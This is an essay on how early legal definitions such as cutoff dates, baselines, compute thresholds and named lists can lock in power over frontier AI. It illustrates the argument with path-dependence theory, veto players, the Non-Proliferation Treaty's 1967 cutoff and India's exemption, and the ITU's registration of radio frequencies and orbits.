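# How early governance categories lock in the distribution of power over frontier AI

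## How can an early definition fix who holds power?

A governance category is a definition in a law or treaty that sorts people, companies, states or things into groups with different rights or duties. Governments need such categories as soon as they begin to regulate a new technology, because a rule has to apply to somebody. They usually write them while the field has few actors and nobody can say how it will develop. Some of these early categories have determined who may do what for more than half a century, while others disappeared within a few years. Legislators are now writing the first categories for the most capable AI systems, and some will be much harder to change than others.

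Most categories take one of four forms:

- A cutoff date decides status once and for all by what an actor had done by then. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 is a nuclear-weapon state.
- A baseline is a past level of activity from which a rule calculates later limits or allowances. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, tied the first limits on a country's consumption to what it had consumed in 1986.
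- A threshold is a number above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its top class, the "model with systemic risk", if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- A list names its members. The United Nations Charter of 1945 gives five states, by name, permanent seats on the Security Council.

Cutoff dates and baselines often involve grandfathering, which lets those already active keep rights that newcomers do not get, or escape duties that newcomers must bear. A date can look neutral and still divide people as its drafters intend, as it did in the voting laws of the American South that gave grandfathering its name. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 set literacy and property tests for voters but exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black man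 in the state could vote on that date, so the exemption went almost entirely to white men, although the clause did not mention race. The US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in 1915.

### Power over frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A statute that covered "whichever models are best at the moment" would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them, so lawmakers have looked for a measurable criterion. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule,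 training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need more than nine months to reach that threshold. The actual frontier moves every few months, but the threshold stays the same until someone amends the law.

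A category of this kind can determine whether a developer may train or release a model, and who has to approve it. It can also determine which duties the developer owes, such as reports, tests and audits, and who has access to the chips that training requires and to models that others have already built. Finally, it can determine who helps make the rules. Policy proposals already cover all of these. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the literature, lists licensing regimes, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs to AI, and new national and international institutions.

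Being left out when a definition is written is easy to overlook because it does no immediate harm. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, argues that the rules for advanced AI are taking shape without substantial African input, and that dependence on other people's technology may be followed by dependence on their governance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the term "definition-takers" for countries and companies that buy, use and regulate AI by thresholds they did not write and cannot revise. According to the paper, the definitions are made by a few leading laboratories, the governments able to regulate them, and the bodies that write standards and benchmarks. It advises definition-taking states to build enough expertise to audit and contest thresholds, which costs less than buying compute. That seems right as far as it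 goes, though expertise would not give those states a vote on the thresholds.

### How a definition hardens

The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, and lose that choice as they invest equipment and money in their first decisions and form habits around them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives this as the reason to study the earliest US hearings on AI oversight. Social scientists call the general pattern path dependence: early choices narrow later ones. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a choice stays in force, whether or not it is still the best one, because changing it has become too costly or because somebody can block the change. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, draws much the same distinction.

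Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, limited the term "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely. The broader claim that "history matters" is too loose to be of much use. He illustrated these processes with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture eventually stabilises at a proportion that nobody can predict beforehand and that depends mostly on the early draws.

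Pierson took much of this from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and no law tells drivers which side of the road to use. They split at random until one side gets well ahead, and then everybody falls in with it. A dog running into the road at the wrong moment could settle the matter for good. His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, one with a taste for each. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds a fixed amount r to its value for the next buyer. A buyer whose taste for B is worth d will nevertheless choose A as soon as

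n_A − n_B > d / r

where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each. With d at 10 and r at 1, a lead of 11 is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and the lead grows with every purchase. To win back the next buyer who prefers B, a government would need a subsidy of just over 1 at that point, and of more than 90 by the time the lead reached 100. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge a technology once this has happened, and that the winner need not be the efficient one.

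The standard real-life example is the typewriter keyboard. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s, and engineers were already finding ways round the jamming typebars that had produced the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which its inventors had adapted to Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices wanted the machines that most typists could use. Because it was cheaper to rearrange a machine's keys than to retrain typists, manufacturers of other layouts switched to QWERTY.

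David believed that the industry had standardised on the wrong system, but this is disputed. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that his article fixed misconceptions in many readers' minds. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis made a broader objection. Investors who can see that an option will be profitable later have every reason to back it now, so markets should seldom get stuck on a path that somebody could profitably improve. Pierson thinks this objection has some force for products but very little for institutions. Nobody can patent a better treaty or raise venture capital for one. Voters and officials also get much poorer information about what is going wrong than prices provide in a market, and a politician who takes on the burden of switching this year will probably leave the benefit to a successor. Pierson accepts that a government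 can sometimes order everybody to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system, but in that case switching was fairly easy and the main difficulty was timing.

A legislature adopts a statutory threshold on a single day, whereas a keyboard layout spreads gradually, so the increasing returns begin after adoption. Suppose a large jurisdiction passes the first AI law with a compute threshold. Developers plan their next models around the threshold, and those above it hire staff and buy software to comply. The compliance system is expensive to set up but gets cheaper to run with practice. It is worth more if a second government requires the same report, and companies will build it for whichever definition they expect to last. Pierson, following Arthur, names these four conditions (set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations) as the sources of increasing returns. The investment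 also changes companies' interests. A company that lobbied against the threshold may come to defend it, because repeal would spare its rivals an expense it has already paid.

An authority that regulates by training compute needs developers to count operations and auditors to check the count. Over the years it builds up forms, methods and past figures, all in FLOP. Anyone who proposes a different measure, such as a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities, has to start without trained auditors or earlier figures for comparison. This alone can keep FLOP in use after people lose confidence in the threshold.

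By then an export regulation, a procurement contract and an insurance policy may have borrowed the definition, because drafting a new one is slow and the old one already has case law. Railways show a similar effect. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it. It took an Act of Parliament in 1846 to settle Britain's "gauge war", one of the examples in Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*. Pierson, drawing on the economic historian Douglass North, expects path dependence to be strongest where many arrangements fit together in this way. Changing the original threshold would then also change the export rule and the insurance policy, each of which has its own defenders.

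An early rule can persist even if nobody wants it frozen, but some people will want that. Pierson treats political authority as a separate source of path dependence, with no counterpart in the economics of keyboards. People whom a rule puts in charge can use their position to write further rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage can become a large one. He adds that such power gets harder to see as it grows, because those who expect to lose stop fighting.

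### Who can block a change

A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change a rule. Tsebelis, who built a general theory on the idea, argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) that the potential for change falls as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

If a rule in a ten-party agreement favours three of the parties, the other seven will want to change it, but the amendment clause determines whether they can.

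| Amendment rule | Votes needed | Can the seven change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 of 10 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| Two thirds | 7 of 10 | Yes, if all seven hold together |
| Three quarters | 8 of 10 | No, they need one favoured party |
| Majority that includes all three favoured parties | 6 of 10 | No, any favoured party can stop them |

Payments could in principle overcome a veto. Suppose each of the seven would gain 1 from the change and each of the three would lose 2. The total gain is 7 and the total loss is 6, so the seven could compensate the three in full and still come out ahead. Under the three-quarters rule, the seven need to buy only one vote, and competition among the three to sell it should keep the price from rising far above 2. If each favoured party has a veto, the seven must buy all three votes, and any one of the three can hold out for the entire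 surplus of 1. The bargain may well fail even though it would leave everybody better off.

The three veto players have the same interest here, so one veto would protect the rule about as well as three. A fourth veto player with quite different interests would make the rule harder to change in any direction, including ones the favoured parties might later want.

The UN Charter comes close to the last row of the table. An amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment that would take away its seat, but they cannot make other governments care about the Council. The seven parties in the example have a similar way out, since they can leave or write another agreement among themselves. Their threat to do so is only as strong as their ability to do without the three, and in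 AI the parties that write the definitions may also have the chips.

### Change without amendment

A rule that nobody can repeal may still change a good deal. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways institutions change over time. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, reformers add new rules beside or on top of the old ones, as when a government adds vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools. In drift, a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. In conversion, the text also stays the same, but people put it to a new use. For example, the bureaucrats who enforced the weak employment provisions of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 worked with civil rights groups and the courts to turn them into something much stronger than what Congress had passed.

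Where defenders of the old rule hold strong vetoes, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the rule leaves little room for interpretation, and drift if it leaves a lot. The Security Council broadly fits this scheme, but also shows its limits. The 1965 enlargement was layering, because it added four elected seats and left the permanent ones unchanged. The change in China's representation was closer to conversion. The Charter still names the Republic of China as a permanent member, but the government in Beijing has held that seat since 1971, when the General Assembly voted to recognise its representatives. This happened because the question came up in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

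Drift is the important case for thresholds. A threshold such as 10^26 operations stays fixed while computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, and these two changes push its effect in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation halves every two years. A training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years, and a duty meant for giant companies will by then fall on small ones. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A developer could then match today's 10^26 model in five years with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the duty would not apply. Which effect is stronger, and how quickly it shows, is an empirical question for each technology, but they are unlikely to cancel out.

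Drift is sometimes accidental, but Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that much of it is political. He found that American social programmes mostly survived the attacks on them after the 1970s but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, partly because opponents blocked attempts to update them. The defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s changed no existing programme, so it did not appear in studies that counted only formal changes. In a case closer to the present subject, Mahoney and Thelen describe how Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by declining to move parliamentary seats towards the growing cities.

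A party that likes the way a rule is drifting therefore only has to prevent an update. The text can be locked in while the distribution of power under it shifts, and the shift may help the people who defend the text. A cutoff date is less exposed to this than a threshold, because advances in technology don't change what an actor had done by a certain day.

### The case for stability

Much of what makes a rule hard to change is deliberate, often for good reason. Pierson gives the example of a monarch who wants the economy to grow. Subjects will invest more if they trust the crown not to seize the proceeds, but they have little reason to trust a promise the monarch can break at will. Handing control of taxation to parliament makes the promise credible because the monarch gives up the power to break it. Independent central banks rest on similar reasoning. Legislators also bind themselves for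 a less noble purpose, since the only way to keep an agency out of their opponents' control may be to give up their own control over it.

A company about to spend several years and a great deal of money on a data centre wants to know which duties will apply to the models it trains there. A government that accepts limits on its own AI programme in return for access to chips needs some assurance that the supplier will not change how it classifies countries a year later. Weak parties may gain the most from rules that nobody can change at short notice, because without settled rules the strong decide case by case.

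*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view among political scientists, which is that systems with more veto players commit to a policy more easily but adapt it less easily when circumstances change. Slow adaptation is a serious drawback for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The need for predictability doesn't by itself show that a particular number or list has to stay fixed, since an investor can often plan just as well around a known procedure for revising it, such as a review at set intervals. Revision is harder when one side permanently gave something up in exchange for the other side's status, because any change then looks like a breach of the bargain.

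Drafters also cannot always tell what their rules will end up protecting. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on the work of Alan Jacobs, describe how Franklin Roosevelt financed Social Security through workers' own contributions, largely to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later the populist threat had gone, and the same arrangement protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

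### Four tests

Many early definitions do no lasting harm. Four questions help identify those that could lock in a distribution of power.

1. Does the category divide benefits unequally? A definition that merely settles a convention, like the side of the road, may be impossible to change and still favour nobody. It is also possible to mistake a burden for a benefit or the reverse, since a costly duty can keep competitors out.
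2. Is it closed to later entrants? A cutoff date is closed by construction, because nobody can go back and qualify. A baseline lets newcomers in but gives them less if they were inactive in the chosen year. Anyone with enough money can cross a compute threshold. A list is as open as its procedure for admission.
3. Do its winners control amendment? This probably counts for more than anything else. In the ten-party example the inequality was the same in every row of the table, and the amendment clause alone decided whether it could last.
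4. Do other rules build on it? The answer here is usually no on the day of enactment and changes over time, so a category that looks easy to revise in its first year may be very hard to revise in its tenth, without anybody having touched the text.

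## Why does a 1967 date still decide which states may have nuclear weapons?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It now has 191 parties, which include almost every state in the world. The treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so its drafters had to separate the states that already had them from all the others. They did this in one sentence of Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

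The United States, the Soviet Union (succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. France first tested in 1960 and China in October 1964. Four other states have nuclear weapons today without the status. India exploded its first device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel had a bomb by about 1967 but has never openly tested one. South Africa built six bombs but exploded none, so after dismantling them it joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

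The treaty forbids nuclear weapons to every party except the five, but it never says that the five have a right to them. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, nonetheless treats the idea that only these five can possess them as central to the treaty. The status brings other advantages, the largest of which concerns safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

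| | Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | No prohibition | Prohibition (Article II) |
| IAEA safeguards | None compulsory | Compulsory on all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
| Nuclear imports from parties | No safeguards condition | Only under safeguards (Article III) |
| Nuclear explosives for mining or canal digging | Free to develop them | Only as a service from others (Article V) |
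| Amendments to the treaty | A permanent veto | A veto only while on the IAEA's board (Article VIII) |
| Disarmament | Duty to negotiate (Article VI) | The same duty |

The five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into some of their civilian plants, but they do so voluntarily and choose the plants themselves. Several governments fought hard in the 1960s over the right to nuclear explosives for civil engineering, but the right had no practical value because no state ever officially asked for the service.

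The definition also affects states that never signed. The treaty forbids its parties from selling nuclear material to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" without safeguards, whether or not the buyer is a party. India has a nuclear arsenal, but sellers bound by the NPT must permanently treat it as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

### A date already in the past

American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the treaty. They co-chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva and usually agreed on a text in private before showing it to the other members. An internal American history, the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), documents these talks in close detail. France left its seat on the committee empty because President de Gaulle considered the negotiations a propaganda exercise. China had no seat and denounced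 the draft as a "hoax". Two of the five states that the definition favoured therefore took no part in writing it. Both joined the treaty only in 1992, when the definition still gave them nuclear-weapon status.

Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the co-chairmen proposed the definition of a nuclear-weapon state in their draft of 24 August 1967, and that it went into the final treaty unchanged. He explains it as a precaution against a state building a weapon after the treaty came into force and so joining the nuclear-weapon states.

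The cutoff date was already nearly eight months in the past when other governments saw the draft. A future date would have given every state close to a bomb a deadline to beat. But the exact day hardly mattered, because any cutoff from 17 October 1964 to 18 May 1974 would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. China first tested on 16 October 1964 and India on 18 May 1974, and no other state openly became a nuclear power in between.

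The drafters had particular countries in mind. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), from a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, lists the states that seemed technically able to build a bomb within ten years, as France and China had done. Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy and Japan were American allies, Sweden and Switzerland were armed neutrals, and India and Israel faced hostile neighbours. Washington also worried about vocabulary. In October 1966 it told its embassies to avoid the term "nuclear power", because a wish for prestige was one reason for building a bomb. Embassies were to use "nuclear-weapon powers" for states that had the bomb and "civil nuclear powers" for those that could build one but had chosen not to.

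The politer name did not persuade everybody. Italy was not ready to sign in 1968 because of the "second-class status" the treaty gave to non-nuclear nations, according to an intelligence report in *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American records. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, in June 1967 that the treaty was discriminatory by its nature and that they should simply acknowledge it.

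### More than thirty vetoes

The negotiators spent much longer on the amendment clause than on the date. The Soviet draft of November 1966 let a majority of the parties amend the treaty, provided the majority included every nuclear-weapon state. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, pointed out that this gave the nuclear powers a veto. He asked whether the Soviet Union would also give one to India and perhaps other near-nuclear states, and his Soviet counterpart said it would not.

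West Germany also objected to giving only the nuclear states a veto over amendments. Britain had proposed extending the veto to members of the IAEA's Board of Governors, which includes the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries, and the Soviet Union accepted this in August 1967. Romania then won a further change, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Nobody has ever amended the NPT. Under the final Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, currently 96 of 191. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA board on the day the proposal circulates. The board has 35 members, which in practice always include the five nuclear-weapon states. Even excluding the occasional member outside the treaty, more than thirty governments each have a veto. Those governments must also all ratify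 the amendment. The UN Charter gives only five states a veto.

The extra vetoes were a concession to the non-nuclear states, and they probably made the definition harder to change. If the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to admit India to their class, Japan or any other treaty party on the IAEA board could still block the change. India would have had a veto too if it had signed the treaty, because it is almost always on the board.

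### What the other states received

States that gave up nuclear weapons wanted something in exchange. Article IV promised them civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI promised negotiations on disarmament. NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear security, describes Article VI in its *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* as the counterweight to the exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states.

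The duty to disarm, which was meant to balance the nuclear-weapon states' privilege, was weakened during drafting. As Timerbaev recounts, the first American and Soviet drafts contained no such duty, and in August 1967 disarmament still appeared only in the preamble. The following month, Mexico proposed an article that would have obliged "each nuclear-weapon State" to negotiate with all speed on a list of measures, including an end to nuclear tests and the destruction of existing stockpiles. The co-chairmen removed the list because they thought arguments over specific measures could prevent agreement on the treaty. Romania asked for concrete steps within five years, but Moscow told its allies that this would wreck the negotiations. Sweden did succeed in adding the words "at an early date".

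The American redraft also made a less noticed change, which survived in the final treaty. It placed the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith on "each of the Parties" instead of each nuclear-weapon state. Fiji therefore has the same obligation as the United States, even though disarmament was where the non-nuclear states most wanted the two classes to have different duties.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion. That duty still has no deadline, whereas a non-nuclear state must renounce nuclear weapons and start negotiating a safeguards agreement as soon as it joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

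The treaty's limited duration gave the non-nuclear states one real source of leverage. The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty. Switzerland replied that it could hardly accept one in a field whose development was so unpredictable, and Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, suggested renewal every five years. The compromise was a 25-year term, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision needed only a simple majority, and no state had a veto. Although the conference could not have rewritten Article IX, it could have granted a short extension while its members waited to see what the five nuclear-weapon states did about disarmament.

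The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995 and on 11 May extended it indefinitely. *NPT Briefing Book* (Simpson and Elbahtimy, 2018) reprints the package that the non-nuclear states received in exchange: a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Middle East still has no such zone. A second 25-year term would have given the majority another vote in 2020. By extending the treaty indefinitely, the majority gave up the only decision about the treaty's future that the five nuclear-weapon states could not veto.

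States that could not change the NPT could still write another treaty. In July 2017 a large group of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its parties on the same terms. It came into force in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined. It has its own cutoff date, 7 July 2017, but only to identify former nuclear-armed states where inspectors must verify disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has signed, and the United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty in a joint statement as soon as it was adopted.

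Within the NPT, the remaining forum is the review conference, held about every five years. It cannot amend the treaty, and by custom it adopts a final document only by consensus. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without adopting one. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, had put forward four versions of the document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

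The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that governments could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of the treaty, which also stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States insisting on mentioning Iran's programme, and also criticises the five nuclear-weapon states for intransigence. When Viet asked for a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

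The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Ukraine. Delegates last agreed on a substantive document in 2010, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

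The 2026 draft mostly reaffirmed older commitments, so adopting it would not have changed the definition in Article IX, and the deadlock does not change it either. The greater danger for the five nuclear-weapon states is that other states stop valuing the bargain and leave the treaty. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. In 1968 an American official warned that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. So far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

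### India gets an exception

In 1967 India's ambassador in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, argued that all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the nuclear powers, should promise not to make nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India also wanted protection from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The superpowers could not agree on a guarantee, and U.S. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that he did not care to have a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India to sign the treaty.

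India presented its refusal to join the treaty as a stand for equality, but it also wanted to keep the option of a bomb. *NPT@50* (Kumar 2020), a study of Indian government papers published by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, finds that the government decided against the treaty before the final joint draft appeared in March 1968. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June, India and France were among the 21 states that abstained, according to the IAEA's list of the votes. Kumar asks elsewhere why India did not test before 1967. One obvious answer is that nobody in New Delhi could have known that the date would matter.

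India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful, but it alarmed nuclear exporters. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club that sets common conditions for nuclear sales. From 1992 the group required any buyer outside the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India could not do that without giving up its weapons programme, so it was largely shut out of the market for reactors and uranium. It tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, but its status under the treaty did not change.

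The United States changed its policy in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal. India would separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors and keep to its moratorium on testing. In return, the United States would change its own law and press other suppliers to sell to India. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors on the civilian list. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards rule, after the United States had pressed the last few objecting governments until they gave in.

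India has since bought uranium or reactors from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others. Like the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, it decides which of its nuclear plants inspectors may see. Critics of the deal say that imported fuel lets India save its own scarce uranium for weapons. India has obtained most of the commercial benefits of nuclear-weapon status, but its legal status has not changed. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* explains that recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state would require amending the 1967 cutoff. India could join the NPT today only by disarming first, as South Africa did.

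India has not got into the Nuclear Suppliers Group either. It applied in 2016 with American support, but China has held up the application, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. Both the exemption and membership required consensus, so the number of vetoes cannot explain why only the exemption passed. I think the application stalled because membership would give India a say over the rules and a veto over later applicants, including Pakistan, China's close partner, while the exemption just lets India buy nuclear goods.

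### Did the date create power or only record it?

One could argue that the date never mattered much, because Article IX only recorded who was powerful in 1967 and gave no state anything new. The five had their arsenals before the definition was written. France and China kept theirs while staying outside the treaty for more than two decades, and five other states, including South Africa, later acquired nuclear weapons without the treaty's permission.

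That is mostly right about the five but less convincing about the states that might have come next. In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. They were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and half of them never acquired any.

The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In a history written for Asterisk magazine with lessons for AI in mind, Carl Robichaud, who helps run a nuclear-weapons programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". In his view, most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. American and Soviet protection reduced the advantages for their allies. The disadvantages grew mainly after 1974,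 when exporters tightened their controls, the IAEA became more competent and the threat of sanctions became more serious. Because these pressures reinforced one another, nobody can say how much the treaty would have achieved alone.

The definition determined which states would bear the growing burdens. Suppose the drafters had left out the date and defined a nuclear-weapon state as any state that had exploded a device. India would have qualified in May 1974 and could have joined the treaty with a veto and no compulsory inspections. Every government considering a bomb would have known that a successful test would end the restrictions it faced. Under the actual definition, a test doesn't end them. India waited 34 years for a partial exemption, even with a huge market and US support. Pakistan has asked for the same exemption and has not received it, although China sells it reactors.

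## Who got the radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and could latecomers get in?

International radio law still lets any state claim a frequency or a place in orbit for a satellite, whereas the nuclear treaty closed its privileged class on a fixed date. A new claimant usually has to protect earlier ones from interference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that records these claims, has run some version of this system for about a century. Latecomer countries have changed parts of it, and some of its loudest critics today are American satellite companies, which are latecomers in this case.

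### Why frequencies and orbits run short

The radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that can carry signals. Use does not deplete it, but two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, and a receiver may get neither signal. Some bands are cheaper to use, so demand concentrates on those.

Operators of most twentieth-century communications satellites also competed for the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it appears to stand still from the ground. A dish can point at it permanently, and a single satellite can reach almost a third of the planet.

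It fills up with radio signals long before the satellites themselves get in each other's way. A dish receives from a cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly

70 × λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D the diameter of the dish. At 4 gigahertz, a common satellite frequency, the wavelength is 7.5 centimetres, so a three-metre dish has a beam 1.75 degrees wide. A second satellite using the same frequency inside that beam would spoil reception from the first. Operators therefore usually keep about two degrees apart, or nearly 1,500 kilometres, which gives 180 positions round the circle. That is not a hard ceiling, since satellites can share a position if they use different frequencies or serve different regions. But a position over the Pacific is no good for broadcasting to Europe, and the best ones went first.

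### How a filing became a right

Radio regulation began with ships. In 1906, 30 maritime states met in Berlin and drew up the first radiotelegraph convention, according to ITU's *Historical Highlights*. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* records that they also established a list of stations. The Washington conference of 1927 produced the first international table of frequency allocations, which divided the spectrum among services such as broadcasting and shipping. It also created a system for governments to give notice of the frequencies they used (ITU dates both to that meeting). Notification was meant to avoid interference, but governments came to treat an early entry as a claim, and some entered frequencies they were not using.

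In 1947 a conference in Atlantic City created the International Frequency Registration Board to examine and record each frequency notice. Delegates also hoped to replace the pre-war claims with a new list based on what each country needed. This failed in the most crowded short-wave bands because governments asked for more than the bands could hold and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the pre-war priorities. In 1951 governments gave up on a complete plan. The failure was an early sign of how hard it is to reallocate frequencies by need once countries hold entries in a register.

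For most satellites the procedure now has three steps:

1. A government files the planned orbit, frequencies and coverage with the ITU.
2. It negotiates with governments whose earlier filings the new satellite might disturb. This is "coordination", and for a complex system it can take years.
3. It notifies the final details, and the ITU records them in the Master International Frequency Register.

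A government loses its place if it does not bring its frequencies into use within seven years. If it meets the deadline, later users must avoid causing it harmful interference. As Galeriu (2018) points out in *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*, no rule obliges a state to give up a position when its satellite wears out after about 15 years, so an operator can launch a replacement and keep the position. The result is a kind of continual grandfathering, in which each filing has priority over those made after it.

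### The latecomers' case

The ITU gives each member one vote, and its membership grew quickly after the Second World War. *Radiofrequency Use and Management* (1982), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counted 65 nations at the 1947 conference and 142 at the general radio conference of 1979. Many of the newcomers had been colonies when other countries made the first claims. Few could expect to launch a satellite soon, and the newcomers feared the good orbital positions would be gone by the time they could.

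The boldest response came from equatorial countries, which lie directly under the geostationary orbit. In Bogotá on 3 December 1976, delegations from Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*. It claimed the stretch of orbit above each country as national territory. Under the declaration, anyone placing a satellite there would need that country's permission, and satellites already in place gave their operators no rights to that stretch of orbit.

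The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate outer space, so the signatories argued that the geostationary orbit is not part of outer space. They said that the treaty never defines the term and that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity. This was a weak argument, since gravity also keeps the Moon and every other satellite in orbit. They made a better political argument that developing countries had lacked scientific advice when the industrial powers drafted the treaty, and that its ban on national appropriation had in practice allowed a "technological partition" of the orbit by whoever could reach it.

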